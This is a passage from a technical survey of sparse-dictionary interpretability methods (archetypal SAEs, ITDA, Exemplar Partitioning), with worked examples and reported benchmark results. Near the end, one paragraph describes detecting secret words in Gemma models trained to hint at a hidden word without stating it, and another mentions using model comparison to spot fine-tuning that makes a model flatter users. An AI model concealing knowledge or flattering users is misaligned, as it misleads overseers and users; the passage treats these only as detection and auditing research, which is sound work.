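| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE appears to combine the accuracy of a TopK SAE with the stability of the older method. Its atoms also more closely matched the directions that image classifiers use to tell classes apart. For the ConvNeXt classifier, with about 32,000 atoms, the average cosine between a class direction and its best-matching atom was 0.56, compared with 0.17 for a TopK SAE.

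In a further test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had an atom whose coefficient could indicate its presence. On DINOv2, the unrelaxed archetypal SAE was right 95 per cent of the time and the TopK SAE 81 per cent. Always answering "absent" would be right in 56 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the number of objects, so the TopK SAE did little better than that. However, each dictionary had exactly as many atoms as there were objects, far fewer than the number of coordinates, so the test doesn't cover superposition.

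Fel and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for stability. If two data matrices A and A′ differ by at most ε, they prove that

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √m ε + 2√m min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖).

The second term remains even when the data are identical. No weighted average of activations can be longer than ‖A‖, so any two archetypal dictionaries built from the same data differ by at most 2√m‖A‖, even if they have no atoms in common.

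### A shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability in these experiments comes from how the dictionaries are initialized. In Fel and colleagues' method, each column of W initially contains a single 1, so every atom starts as one of the centroids. K-means gives the same centroids in every run, so all the dictionaries are identical before training begins. The TopK SAEs in the comparison start from different random dictionaries.

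Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on activations from Pythia-160M. They measured the distance between two runs as 1 minus the cosine between an atom and its closest match in the other run, averaged over all atoms. With the shared start, the distance between archetypal SAEs stayed at zero throughout training. With random starts, the archetypal constraint made independent runs converge more slowly. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen to about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

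They also found that cosines can be misleading when the average activation is far from zero. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. The average cosine between the DINOv2 centroids was 0.30 before centring and almost exactly zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code. An average cosine of 0.30 is too low to account for a stability of 0.927, so the shared start is probably the more important explanation.

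This criticism concerns only stability. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether archetypal atoms have other advantages, such as being easier to relate to the data.

### From weighted averages to single columns

Column selection is a special case of the archetypal dictionary. If a column of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the corresponding atom is one recorded activation. If every column has this form, D = AW is a matrix of chosen columns of A, and its distance from the data is zero. Fel and colleagues note the same about separable factorization, which looks for pure columns. But this applies only when W combines the activations themselves. With P in place of A, a single 1 selects a centroid, which for DINOv2 averages almost 8,000 patches.

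An atom that is an average of activations cannot be traced to a single text or image. One can list the activations with the largest weights, but there may be many of them, with little in common. The average may also be unlike any of them. For example, the average of four perpendicular activations of equal length has a cosine of only 0.5 with each.

Averaging over many tokens that share a feature also has an advantage, because it largely removes the details specific to each token, which a chosen column keeps. Archetypal dictionaries can therefore represent the shared feature more cleanly, but they lose the direct link to one piece of text.

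### Mixtures inside the convex hull

An atom inside the convex hull can still combine several features, because the hull contains every recorded activation, including mixtures. In the three-column example, the hull is the triangle with corners (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), so an archetypal dictionary can contain the mixture (2, 1) as easily as either pure column. The average of all three columns, (4/3, 2/3), also points in the direction of the mixture.

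The hull can even exclude the pure features. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) but always occur together, as in the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). Every weighted average of these activations lies on the line segment between them, so the closest an atom can come to the direction of the first feature is (2, 1), with a cosine of 0.89. To point exactly along the feature, the atom would need a correction Λ of length at least 1, almost half the length of either activation.

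If the activations are centred and span the whole space, the constraint no longer excludes any direction. The origin then lies inside their hull, so the hull contains at least a short vector in every direction, and larger coefficients can compensate for short atoms. Subtracting the mean from the three-column example gives (2/3, −2/3), (−4/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/3). The hull of these points contains (2/3, 0) and (0, 1/3), which point along the two pure features, but it also contains vectors along every mixture of them. The same applies to the centroids, because their average, weighted by cluster size, is also zero. Whether training finds the pure directions then depends on the sparsity of the codes and on the starting point, as in any other SAE.

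*HiPACE* (2026) argues heuristically that archetypal atoms for specific features remain contaminated by related features, but it assumes this contamination instead of deriving it from the shape of the hull. It also reports that archetypal SAEs collapsed on Pythia activations.

### Starting from data points

Data can also guide where atoms start in training without restricting where they end up. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of atoms that had stopped being active to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. This allowed a dictionary of the same size to represent more features.

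The procedure resembles adaptive sampling, which also favours activations with large residuals. An activation that the SAE reconstructs badly may contain a rare feature that the dictionary lacks. But it probably also contains common features, so the reset atom starts as a mixture. Training can then separate the rare feature from the rest, whereas column selection would keep the mixture. The residual might be a better starting direction than the activation, because it leaves out what the other atoms already explain.

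Atoms from earlier SAEs can also be starting points. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of several runs, removed near-duplicates and started new SAEs from those most likely to reappear. After brief training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones and contained far fewer unstable atoms. SAEs that started from the least stable atoms did much worse. This is again selection, but from learned directions instead of recorded activations.

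### Selecting atoms by column norm

Selection can also happen while an SAE computes its codes. Oozeer and colleagues restrict each batch to a pool of high-scoring atoms and present this as a form of column subset selection. Each atom has a column of encoder outputs, and the method uses the column's length as a quick substitute for leverage. But it scores each atom separately, so it can select redundant atoms.

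A test on Pythia-160M compared an SAE restricted to a pool of atoms with one that chooses from all atoms. The pool was five times as large as the average number of active atoms per token. When a simple classifier used five atoms to detect a given concept, restricting the pool raised its accuracy from 80.2 to 85.1 per cent. With ten atoms, the restriction lowered accuracy from 87.6 to 85.6 per cent. The restricted SAE also left more of the variance unexplained, 4.7 per cent compared with 2.5 per cent, but it reduced absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a more general feature should also cover.

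The selection did not make the dictionaries more stable. Between runs with different seeds, the average cosine between an atom and its closest match was 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the unrestricted SAE. With more than 65,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, random directions would have closest matches at about 0.15, so the restricted SAEs were only slightly more similar than chance. Short training probably contributed, since Oozeer and colleagues used 25 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion.

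## Dictionaries made of recorded activations: ITDA, 2025

An archetypal SAE averages many recorded activations to form each atom. In 2025 Patrick Leask, Neel Nanda and Noura Al Moubayed proposed using a single recorded activation as each atom. Their method, *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, also replaces the trained encoder with matching pursuit, which computes each code by picking one atom at a time.

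ITDA was meant to address two practical problems with SAEs. They were so expensive to train that most academic researchers relied on published ones, which existed only for models of up to 27 billion parameters. SAEs trained on different models were also hard to compare, because nothing links the atoms of one to the atoms of another. ITDA's atoms are recorded activations, each of which comes from a piece of text, and one can give the same text to any model.

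### Building the dictionary

ITDA has two main settings: L0, the largest number of atoms allowed in a code, and an error threshold τ. It starts with a small dictionary, for instance the most common activations, and reads the training text once. For each activation a, it takes three steps:

1. Compute a code z for a that uses at most L0 atoms of the current dictionary D.
2. Compute the squared error ‖a − Dz‖².
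3. If the error is greater than τ, add a to the dictionary, rescaled to length one.

The user doesn't choose the number of atoms directly. A lower threshold generally gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error.

In the three-column example, suppose the dictionary already contains (2, 0) and (0, 1), with L0 = 1 and τ = 0.5. The next activation is (2, 1). The best single atom is (2, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 1). The squared error is 1, which exceeds τ, so ITDA adds (2, 1) as a third atom. Pivoted QR could not add it, because (2, 1) is in the span of the first two atoms and has zero residual. Like Krause and Cevher's method, ITDA measures the error of a sparse code, so the dictionary can grow beyond d atoms.

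With L0 = 2, the two pure columns reconstruct (2, 1) exactly, so ITDA does not add it. Whether ITDA adds a mixture therefore depends on how many atoms a code may use and on what the dictionary already contains.

The threshold also keeps atoms apart. Let θ be the angle between a and the line through the nearest atom. The first step of matching pursuit leaves a squared error of ‖a‖² sin²θ, and later steps cannot increase it. ITDA therefore adds a only if

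‖a‖² sin²θ > τ.

If all activations have length 1 and τ is 0.1, each new atom must be more than 18 degrees from the line through every existing atom. This limits the size of the dictionary no matter how much text ITDA processes, although the limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Near-duplicates can still enter when ITDA processes activations in batches, so Leask and colleagues remove repeated atoms afterwards.

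The same inequality implies that, without prior rescaling, ITDA never adds an activation whose squared length is below τ, whatever its direction, but can add a very long one even when the angle is small.

Leask and colleagues describe plain matching pursuit, but their pseudocode for building the dictionary uses orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which refits all coefficients after each pick. The two can produce different dictionaries. For example, let L0 = 2 and τ = 0.5, and suppose (2, 1) and (2, 0) are already atoms when (0, 1) arrives. OMP reconstructs it exactly as (2, 1) − (2, 0) and adds nothing. Plain matching pursuit has an error of 0.64 after two steps, which exceeds τ, so it adds (0, 1) to the dictionary.

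### How ITDA differs from column subset selection

Like column subset selection, ITDA keeps actual columns of A and prefers those that the chosen columns reconstruct badly. But pivoted QR compares all the residuals and takes the longest, whereas ITDA accepts any activation above the threshold as soon as it arrives. This makes a single pass possible, and it also makes the result depend on the order of the text. With L0 = 1, τ = 0.9 and an empty dictionary at the start, the same three columns can give dictionaries of one, two or three atoms:

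| Order of arrival | Resulting dictionary |
|---|---|
| (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (2, 1) |
| (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) |

If the mixture comes first, it reconstructs each pure column with an error of 0.8, and neither enters the dictionary. Leask and colleagues expect the order of the data to be very important for language models and suggest adjusting it to improve the method.

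The ITDA paper gives no relative-error guarantee, and the algorithm as it stands cannot have one that holds for every matrix. In the first row of the table, the total squared error is 1.6, and it would stay the same with L0 = 2 because the dictionary has only one atom. The best rank-2 approximation has zero error, so no multiple of its error can bound 1.6.

The threshold does not even limit the final error on the training data. Suppose L0 is 2, τ is 0.1 and the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The activation (1, 1, 0) has an exact code, so ITDA does not add it. Later, (1, 1, 0.5) has an error of 0.25, so ITDA adds it as an atom. Coding (1, 1, 0) again now leaves an error of about 0.21, more than twice the threshold, because matching pursuit picks the new atom first.

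The best dictionary of the same size and sparsity is a more relevant standard for ITDA than A_k, because A_k uses the same k directions for every token, while ITDA can use different atoms for each. Krause and Cevher's work makes this kind of comparison, but their guarantee is for an algorithm that compares all the candidates at every step.

### Cost

Leask and colleagues found that ITDA reached its best performance after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs they compared it with had used hundreds of millions. Building an ITDA dictionary for GPT-2 small took about 8 minutes, and training an SAE took two to eight hours, depending on the SAE's size. ITDA was therefore 15 to 60 times faster in this comparison, less than the factor of 100 given in the lay summary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* on the conference website.

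The small amount of data matters most for large models, where recording activations takes a lot of computation. Leask and colleagues built dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 from a million activations, on a single consumer graphics card. They collected the activations with separate software for accessing the internals of large models, and did not run the models on that card. The dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion-parameter model has 17,939 atoms, so ITDA kept about 1.8 per cent of the activations. Activations in this model have 8,192 coordinates, so the dictionary is overcomplete by a factor of about 2.2.

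Model size is now less of an obstacle to training SAEs, at least for well-funded groups. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports recording 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. ITDA's low data requirement is still useful to researchers without such equipment, or to anyone who needs dictionaries for hundreds of layers and training checkpoints.

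The dictionary takes little computation to build, but encoding activations with it by matching pursuit takes more than encoding them with an ordinary SAE. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* points out that each step of the pursuit takes as much computation as an ordinary SAE's entire encoding step. A code with 40 atoms therefore takes about 40 times as much. Computing the inner products between atoms in advance, as Valentin and colleagues do, would avoid much of this computation.

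### Reconstruction on Pythia and Gemma

Leask and colleagues tested how much information the codes preserve by replacing a model's activations with reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted text, on the same kind of scale as Wang and colleagues. Leask and colleagues cut the ITDA dictionaries to a fixed size to compare them with SAEs, which have a fixed number of atoms.

On two small Pythia models (70 million and 160 million parameters), ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs, the kind Bricken and colleagues trained, but worse than the newer TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Leask and colleagues suggest that users can compensate with larger dictionaries because ITDA needs so little compute, but they add that a dictionary's size also affects how interpretable it is.

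The shortfall could come from the coding method or from the atoms, and other experiments suggest it comes from the atoms. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* tests matching pursuit with about 32,000 learned atoms on the same Gemma model. This SAE reconstructed activations better than two other kinds of SAE with equally sparse codes. The settings differ from those of Leask and colleagues, but matching pursuit can evidently reconstruct Gemma's activations well when the atoms are learned.

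*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied the coding step on artificial data with known atoms and coefficients, though it did not test ITDA. It kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and replaced the encoder's codes with codes optimised separately for each data point. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 atoms that had recovered the true dictionary well, this raised the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 atoms, the SAE had failed to find the true dictionary, and the correlation stayed at 0.02. Better coding is therefore an advantage of dropping the encoder, but it does not make up for a poor dictionary. When the paper also optimised the codes throughout training, while still learning the atoms, it recovered both almost perfectly in all 16 of its artificial settings.

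Recorded atoms also contain details of their own contexts. In the matrix used to prove the limit 1 + k/r for column selection, the tokens in a group share a direction, but each also has a small component of its own. A single recorded atom then leaves almost twice the error of a learned atom that points along the shared direction. Averaging several tokens from the group reduces the extra error, but in ITDA each of those tokens counts toward the L0 limit on atoms.

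ITDA also does not subtract the average activation before coding, whereas an SAE has a vector of constants for this purpose. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that residual stream activations share a large common offset. Without centring, the first atom in an ITDA code may mostly account for this offset. None of this explains why the gap was so much larger on Gemma than on Pythia.

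### Interpretability scores

Leask and colleagues also ran parts of SAEBench. In automated interpretability, a language model describes an atom based on texts where the atom has different coefficients, then uses the description to predict which other texts the atom responds to. In sparse probing, a simple classifier must detect a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the one, two or five most relevant atoms, or from all atoms.

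The ITDA paper's introduction describes the method's automated interpretability scores as comparable to those of SAEs, but its discussion section says that ITDA does worse on interpretability tasks than recent designs such as TopK SAEs, though often about as well as ReLU SAEs. The paper therefore does not recommend replacing SAEs where good ones are already available, for instance in work that traces how features interact inside a model.

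The ITDA paper urges strong caution about all of these scores. ITDA codes can contain negative coefficients, so picking the most relevant atoms does not mean quite the same thing as it does for an SAE. The paper omits two other SAEBench tests because ITDA does not satisfy their assumptions about the decoder. It also questions whether automated interpretability is a good measure even for SAEs, citing work in which SAEs appeared to interpret language models with random weights.

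Good reconstruction is not a reliable substitute for such tests either. The matching-pursuit SAEs on Gemma reconstructed activations best but did clearly worse than ordinary SAEs at sparse probing, with both one and sixteen atoms. They also showed more absorption of general features by specific ones. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* therefore advises against using them as a first choice for interpretability. An improved ITDA that closed the reconstruction gap might still have these problems, since it would use the same kind of encoder.

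### What the labels reveal

Every ITDA atom comes labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. Leask and colleagues examined whether these labels describe what the atoms respond to, using three atoms hand-picked from the 17,939 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Atom 50 comes from the word "How" at the start of an article about a television detective. All the listed examples with a coefficient above 2 contain "How". Three of them begin "Q: How" and have the same coefficient, 4.331, as expected, because the model processes text from left to right and its activation for "How" cannot depend on the rest of the question. None of these examples involves detectives or television, so the token, not the surrounding text, explains the atom.

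Atom 16,990 has the token "surprising" as its label. The atom responds to "astounds", "Surprising" and "Unbelievable", among other words, so the token's meaning matters more here than the exact word.

Atom 17,002 is difficult to interpret from its label, which is the token "a" in a web page advertising homework help. The texts on which it has its largest coefficients are mostly about offers of help, particularly to students. A reader who saw only the token would misunderstand the atom, and one who read the whole prompt might guess the right topic but couldn't tell whether the word or the topic mattered.

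The evidence for a homework feature is thin. Leask and colleagues list five examples for this atom with coefficients above 2. The two with the highest coefficients come from the same advertisement as the atom, so they mainly show that the atom resembles its neighbours in the original text. Of the other three, one offers support with studying, one offers help to businesses, and one is a comment about software libraries "that a) do not change frequently", which is unrelated to homework but contains an "a". The coefficients may therefore depend on both the token and the context.

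Three selected atoms are not enough to determine how often labels are misleading. Measuring that would require drawing atoms at random, showing people only the labels, and testing whether they can predict which new texts the atoms respond to. These texts should not overlap with those used to build the dictionary.

With the labels, a reader can also see an entire code as a list of texts. In one of Leask and colleagues' examples with L0 = 40, the activation comes from a passage about obtaining information in a patent for a camera system. The largest coefficient, 4.2, belongs to an atom from a text about electronic imaging for processing cheques. The next three atoms come from descriptions of electrical components and a touch screen, also in patent language. The fifth, with a coefficient of 2.0, comes from an account of pregnancy whose author tried to gather information about labour pains, and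 it has little in common with the camera patent except the word "information".

Judging by the first few atoms, the activation plausibly combines imaging, patent language and the word "information", but the reader has to infer this by working out what each text shares with the patent. Later atoms come from texts about walking speed in old age, dental implants and the motion of the Moon, and their coefficients are smaller but not negligible. Some of these atoms may correct for irrelevant parts of the earlier ones, such as cheques or pregnancy.

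Negative coefficients are even harder to interpret. Atom 50 has a coefficient of −3.6 on a sentence about a detox phase, and it is unclear what it would mean for that sentence to contain the opposite of "How". Leask and colleagues report that large negative values are very rare, at about seven in a million.

### ITDA on an image model

The main independent test of ITDA is *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025). It applies ITDA to FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using activations from positions in the image.

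Here ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with dictionaries of similar size, the reverse of the result on Gemma. However, the two methods used differently preprocessed data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing atoms rather than learning them. SAEs trained on the raw activations had more than 99 per cent dead atoms, because a few dozen directions contained most of the variance. Shabalin and colleagues therefore whitened the SAE's training data, which gives every direction the same variance, but only standardised the coordinates for ITDA.

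The ITDA paper measured interpretability by marking in blue the parts of several pictures where an atom was active, asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe the common pattern, and then asking it to judge whether the description fitted other pictures. ITDA and SAE dictionaries of 64,000 atoms scored about equally, and both scored higher than individual neurons.

When Shabalin and colleagues looked at the pictures, they saw a difference that the scores did not reflect. ITDA's atoms usually responded to general properties such as colours, textures or regions of the picture, while the SAE's atoms more often responded to objects such as hats and faces. This could be because ITDA uses whole activations as atoms, although the pictures do not establish that. A recorded activation combines object, colour and texture, and two positions that show different objects can still be similar in colour and texture.

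The ITDA paper also tested three changes to the method: limiting how many atoms it could add early on, merging atoms by clustering after training, and adding the residual to the dictionary instead of the activation. None gave significantly better reconstruction for a given dictionary size. A residual doesn't correspond to a single recorded activation, so it lacks the clear label that an activation has. Storing activations keeps that label without a significant loss in reconstruction.

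### Describing activations by their similarity to anchors

ITDA's approach to comparing models comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. Two networks trained from different random starting points may represent the same inputs in very similar arrangements, but rotated or at a different scale. Their coordinates then cannot be compared directly. Moschella and colleagues choose a set of inputs called anchors and describe every other input by the cosines between its activation and those of the anchors:

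r(a) = (cos(a, c₁), cos(a, c₂), …, cos(a, cₘ)).

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all activations leaves these cosines unchanged. For example, with (2, 0) and (0, 1) as anchors, the activation (2, 1) has cosines (0.89, 0.45). If a second model has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, its activation for the same input is (−1, 2), and the cosines with the rotated anchors are still 0.89 and 0.45.

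Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different texts. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was only 0.01. When they described each word by its cosine similarity to 300 random anchor words instead, the average rose to 0.86, and the closest match for a word in the other set was usually the word itself. They also connected the first part of one network to the last part of another without further training, since both parts could work with the same list of cosines.

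*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) emphasises that the method requires inputs that correspond across the two models. The method also assumes that angles stay the same from model to model. If a second model stretches one coordinate, so that (2, 1) becomes (2, 2), the cosine with the first anchor falls from 0.89 to 0.71.

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces the random anchors with learned ones and the cosines with whitened inner products, which have the form aᵀS⁻¹c, where S is the covariance matrix of the activations. These products stay the same when any invertible linear map is applied to all the centred data, so stretching a coordinate has no effect. The whitened inner product of a centred activation with itself is, up to a constant factor, its leverage score for k = d.

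An ITDA dictionary is also a set of anchors, and matching pursuit starts by computing the activation's inner product with each one. ITDA differs in that it selects the anchors by reconstruction error and keeps only a few coefficients per activation.

### Comparing models by shared entries

Leask and colleagues compare two models without using the coefficients at all. They build a dictionary for each model from the same text and treat each dictionary as a set of labels, D₀ and D₁. The similarity of the models is the Jaccard index,

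|D₀ ∩ D₁| / |D₀ ∪ D₁|,

the number of prompt-and-token pairs in both dictionaries divided by the number in at least one. If the second model's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, every inner product is the same, so ITDA makes the same choices and the index is 1. Rescaling the activations can change the dictionary unless the threshold is rescaled as well.

The ITDA paper tested the index on a layer-matching task. Given two models with the same design but different random starting points, the layer most similar to layer 5 of one should be layer 5 of the other. The test used five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The table shows how often each measure identified the right layer. SVCCA and linear CKA are standard ways of comparing two sets of activations for the same inputs.

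| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Cosines with random anchors | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Overlap of ITDA dictionaries | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ITDA has a clear advantage over random anchors only on GPT-2 medium. On GPT-2 small, with five models of about a dozen layers each, a difference of 0.01 is two or three matches out of roughly 250. Most of the improvement over CKA therefore comes from using anchors, which both ITDA and the random-anchor method do.

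Part of ITDA's success might also come from dictionary size. The index cannot exceed the size of the smaller dictionary divided by the size of the larger, so dictionaries with 1,000 and 2,000 entries can score at most 0.5. If activation norms grow from layer to layer and the threshold stays the same, later layers will tend to have larger dictionaries. Two layers at the same depth could then match partly because their dictionaries are the same size. Repeating the test with dictionaries of equal size would show how much this matters.

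To compare whole models, Leask and colleagues combined the dictionaries from all layers. The index was 0.56 to 0.59 between versions of the same GPT-2 model and 0.46 to 0.47 between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For dictionaries of equal size, this means the versions share 72 to 74 per cent of their entries, and the small and medium models share about 63 per cent. So much of the overlap does not depend on the particular model. Some tokens may be difficult to reconstruct in any model, and the fixed order of the text also makes the same choices more likely. The high overlap is therefore weaker evidence of common features than a similar overlap between independently trained SAEs would be.

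The index can also miss similarities. If one dictionary contains "surprising" and the other contains "astounds" from a different text, they count as different entries, even if the atoms play the same role. An early difference between the dictionaries can change which activations ITDA adds later, as in the three-column example. Labels are also not directly comparable between models that tokenize text differently.

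Leask and colleagues also followed Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters through training. Every 10,000 steps, they built dictionaries for all layers except the last and compared them with the dictionaries from the end of training. For the first two layers, the index approached 1 during the last third of training. The other layers did not settle, and at the second-to-last checkpoint their similarity to the final state decreased with depth. Earlier studies with SVCCA and CKA had also found that early layers settle first.

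The ITDA paper suggests using the same comparison to find out how fine-tuning changes a model, for instance whether it becomes more inclined to flatter users, but leaves this for future work. The index alone would show only that the dictionaries differ. Learning what had changed would require reading the entries that appear in only one of them, and the result would depend on how well the labels describe those entries.

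## One representative per region: Exemplar Partitioning, 2026

Exemplar Partitioning, which Jessica Rumbelow proposed in May 2026 and later revised, stores an activation when nothing already in the dictionary is close to it, whereas ITDA stores one when a sum of a few dictionary atoms cannot reconstruct it. Each stored activation, which Rumbelow calls an exemplar, represents a region of activation space, and every activation belongs to exactly one region.

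### Building the regions

The method is a form of leader clustering, a one-pass procedure that Rumbelow takes from a 1975 book by John Hartigan. A sample of activations first supplies their mean μ and a distance threshold. Rumbelow centres each activation a and rescales it to length one,

x = (a − μ)/‖a − μ‖,

and defines the distance between two activations as 1 minus the cosine between their rescaled versions. The threshold is a percentile p of the distances between pairs of sampled activations. With p = 1, for example, 1 per cent of the pairs are closer together than the threshold. The method then reads the text once and takes these steps for each activation:

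1. Find the nearest exemplar.
2. If it is within the threshold, add the activation to that exemplar's region and update the region's running average.
3. Otherwise, make the activation the exemplar of a new region.

It stops when a whole batch of 16,384 activations produces no new region. From then on, a new activation belongs to the region of its nearest exemplar, however far away that is.

A smaller percentile gives more and smaller regions, as the following results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show.

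| Percentile p | Regions | Activations processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5.0 million |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15.1 million |

A published SAE with about 16,000 atoms for the same model was trained on 4 billion activations. Rumbelow notes that activation counts do not directly measure computation, because leader clustering compares each activation with all the exemplars. But even the largest dictionary in the table needs at most 3.1 × 10¹¹ such comparisons, while encoding the SAE's training data once takes about 6.6 × 10¹³ inner products.

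The number of regions also depends on the text. With p = 8 at layer 20, conversations produced 89 regions, mathematics problems 54 and code 42. These counts depend on the stopping rule too, because later text could produce new regions even after a batch that produced none.

In the three-column example, the mean of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) is (4/3, 2/3). After centring, the distance from the mixture (2, 1) is 0.68 to (2, 0) and 1.76 to (0, 1), and the two pure columns are 1.86 apart. With a threshold of 1, the method therefore puts (2, 0) and (2, 1) in one region and (0, 1) in another. Whichever of (2, 0) and (2, 1) arrives first becomes the exemplar.

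### Covering the data instead of rebuilding it

Column subset selection minimises projection error, while Exemplar Partitioning aims to keep every activation close to an exemplar. Every activation the method has processed lies within the threshold angle φ of some exemplar, and this remains true as the dictionary grows because it never removes an exemplar. ITDA has no such guarantee, because a new atom can make the code of an earlier activation worse.

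The number of exemplars also has an upper limit that does not depend on the order of the text. Any two exemplars are more than φ apart, so a ball of radius φ/2 can contain at most one of them. If N such balls cover the data, the method creates at most N regions.

None of this guarantees a small reconstruction error. The code for an activation is only the name of its region, which takes less than 8 bits for 203 regions. Adding a multiple of the region's direction to the overall mean still roughly rebuilds the activation. With 203 regions, this explains 50 per cent of the variance using the exemplar's direction and 53 per cent using the region's average direction.

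Other clustering methods can explain more variance. In a weekend experiment described in *StefanHex's Shortform*, k-means explained 72 to 87 per cent, which is comparable to basic SAEs but less than better ones. StefanHex regards the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. However, it does suggest that an SAE's high explained variance alone is weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features.

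### Exemplars against averages

Rumbelow's main test uses AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts and, for each concept, texts that contain it and texts that don't. A direction gives each text a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Rumbelow ran the test on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, using either the exemplar or the region's average as the direction.

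| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Supervised probes | 0.946 |
| Region averages, best threshold | 0.937 |
| Exemplars, same threshold | 0.832 |
| Region averages, finest threshold | 0.930 |
| Exemplars, finest threshold | 0.914 |
| SAE-A, the strongest SAE baseline | 0.911 |

The averages therefore give the best result, which beats SAE-A and comes close to supervised probes. The recorded activations do much worse at the same threshold.

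A likely reason is that an exemplar, like an ITDA atom, contains details of its own context. Suppose the members of a region share one direction but otherwise differ, so that any two have a cosine of 0.36. The exemplar then has a cosine of 0.36 with every other member, while the average of many members has a cosine of about 0.6 with each. In a tighter region where any two members have a cosine of 0.81, the average has a cosine of about 0.9 with each, so the choice between exemplar and average matters less. This fits the smaller gap at the finest threshold. A finer dictionary also offers more exemplars to choose from for each concept.

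Requiring an actual data point thus lowers performance by 0.105 at one threshold and 0.016 at the other. Rumbelow's method avoids most of this loss by keeping both vectors. The exemplar defines the region's position and links it to a text, and the average supplies the direction. However, this makes the link looser, because the text produced the exemplar, not the direction used to detect the concept.

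In an online forum comment on an earlier version of these results, Riya Tyagi pointed out that the test selects the best region for each concept. A high score shows that a good region exists, but not that a typical region is good. Tyagi also questioned the use of AUROC, because it evaluates graded scores, whereas region membership is binary.

### What the regions preserve

In another test, Rumbelow described each text only by the share of its tokens in each region, then trained linear classifiers on these shares to predict properties such as an author's sentiment, the topic of a news story or the language of a text. With 203 regions, the classifiers reached 82 per cent of the accuracy of classifiers that used the full activations. The figure rose to 85 per cent with 1,193 regions, 89 per cent with 5,129 and 90.5 per cent with 20,295.

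These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is. The full-activation classifiers are right 95.9 per cent of the time. If half the texts in each task have the property being tested, guessing would reach 52 per cent of that accuracy. Measured as improvement over guessing, 203 regions would then preserve about 62 per cent and 20,295 regions about 80 per cent. The largest dictionary also gives the classifier almost nine times as many numbers per text as the original activation, which has 2,304.

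Rumbelow applied the method to 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. For each version, Rumbelow recorded activations from 500 conversations, but only at the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's replies, and ran the same conversations through the original model. A region was a candidate if it contained activations from the trained version and none from the original. To interpret a candidate, Rumbelow looked for the vocabulary tokens whose embedding vectors were closest in direction to the region's average.

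In 17 of the 21 models, some candidate had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 the word came first. For two more models, the top tokens were related to the secret, such as "novels" for "book". The method found nothing useful for "rock" and "salt".

The right candidate is easier to recognise if one already knows the secret. A rule restricted to the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained version found the word in 13 models. Exemplars also contribute little to the interpretation here. The average reveals the word, but the exemplar's token cannot, because every recorded activation comes from one of the same two formatting tokens.

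Exemplars are more useful for comparing models, because both models can process the same prompt. Rumbelow built dictionaries for Gemma and Llama from the same prompts. Running a Gemma region's exemplar prompt through Llama gives a Llama region, and running that region's exemplar prompt through Gemma gives a Gemma region again. Averaged over all pairs of layers, this round trip returned to the starting region for 34.5 per cent of regions in the base models and 32.4 per cent in the instruction-tuned ones. This method can match regions whose exemplars come from different prompts, whereas ITDA's index counts only identical entries.

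### Reordering the text

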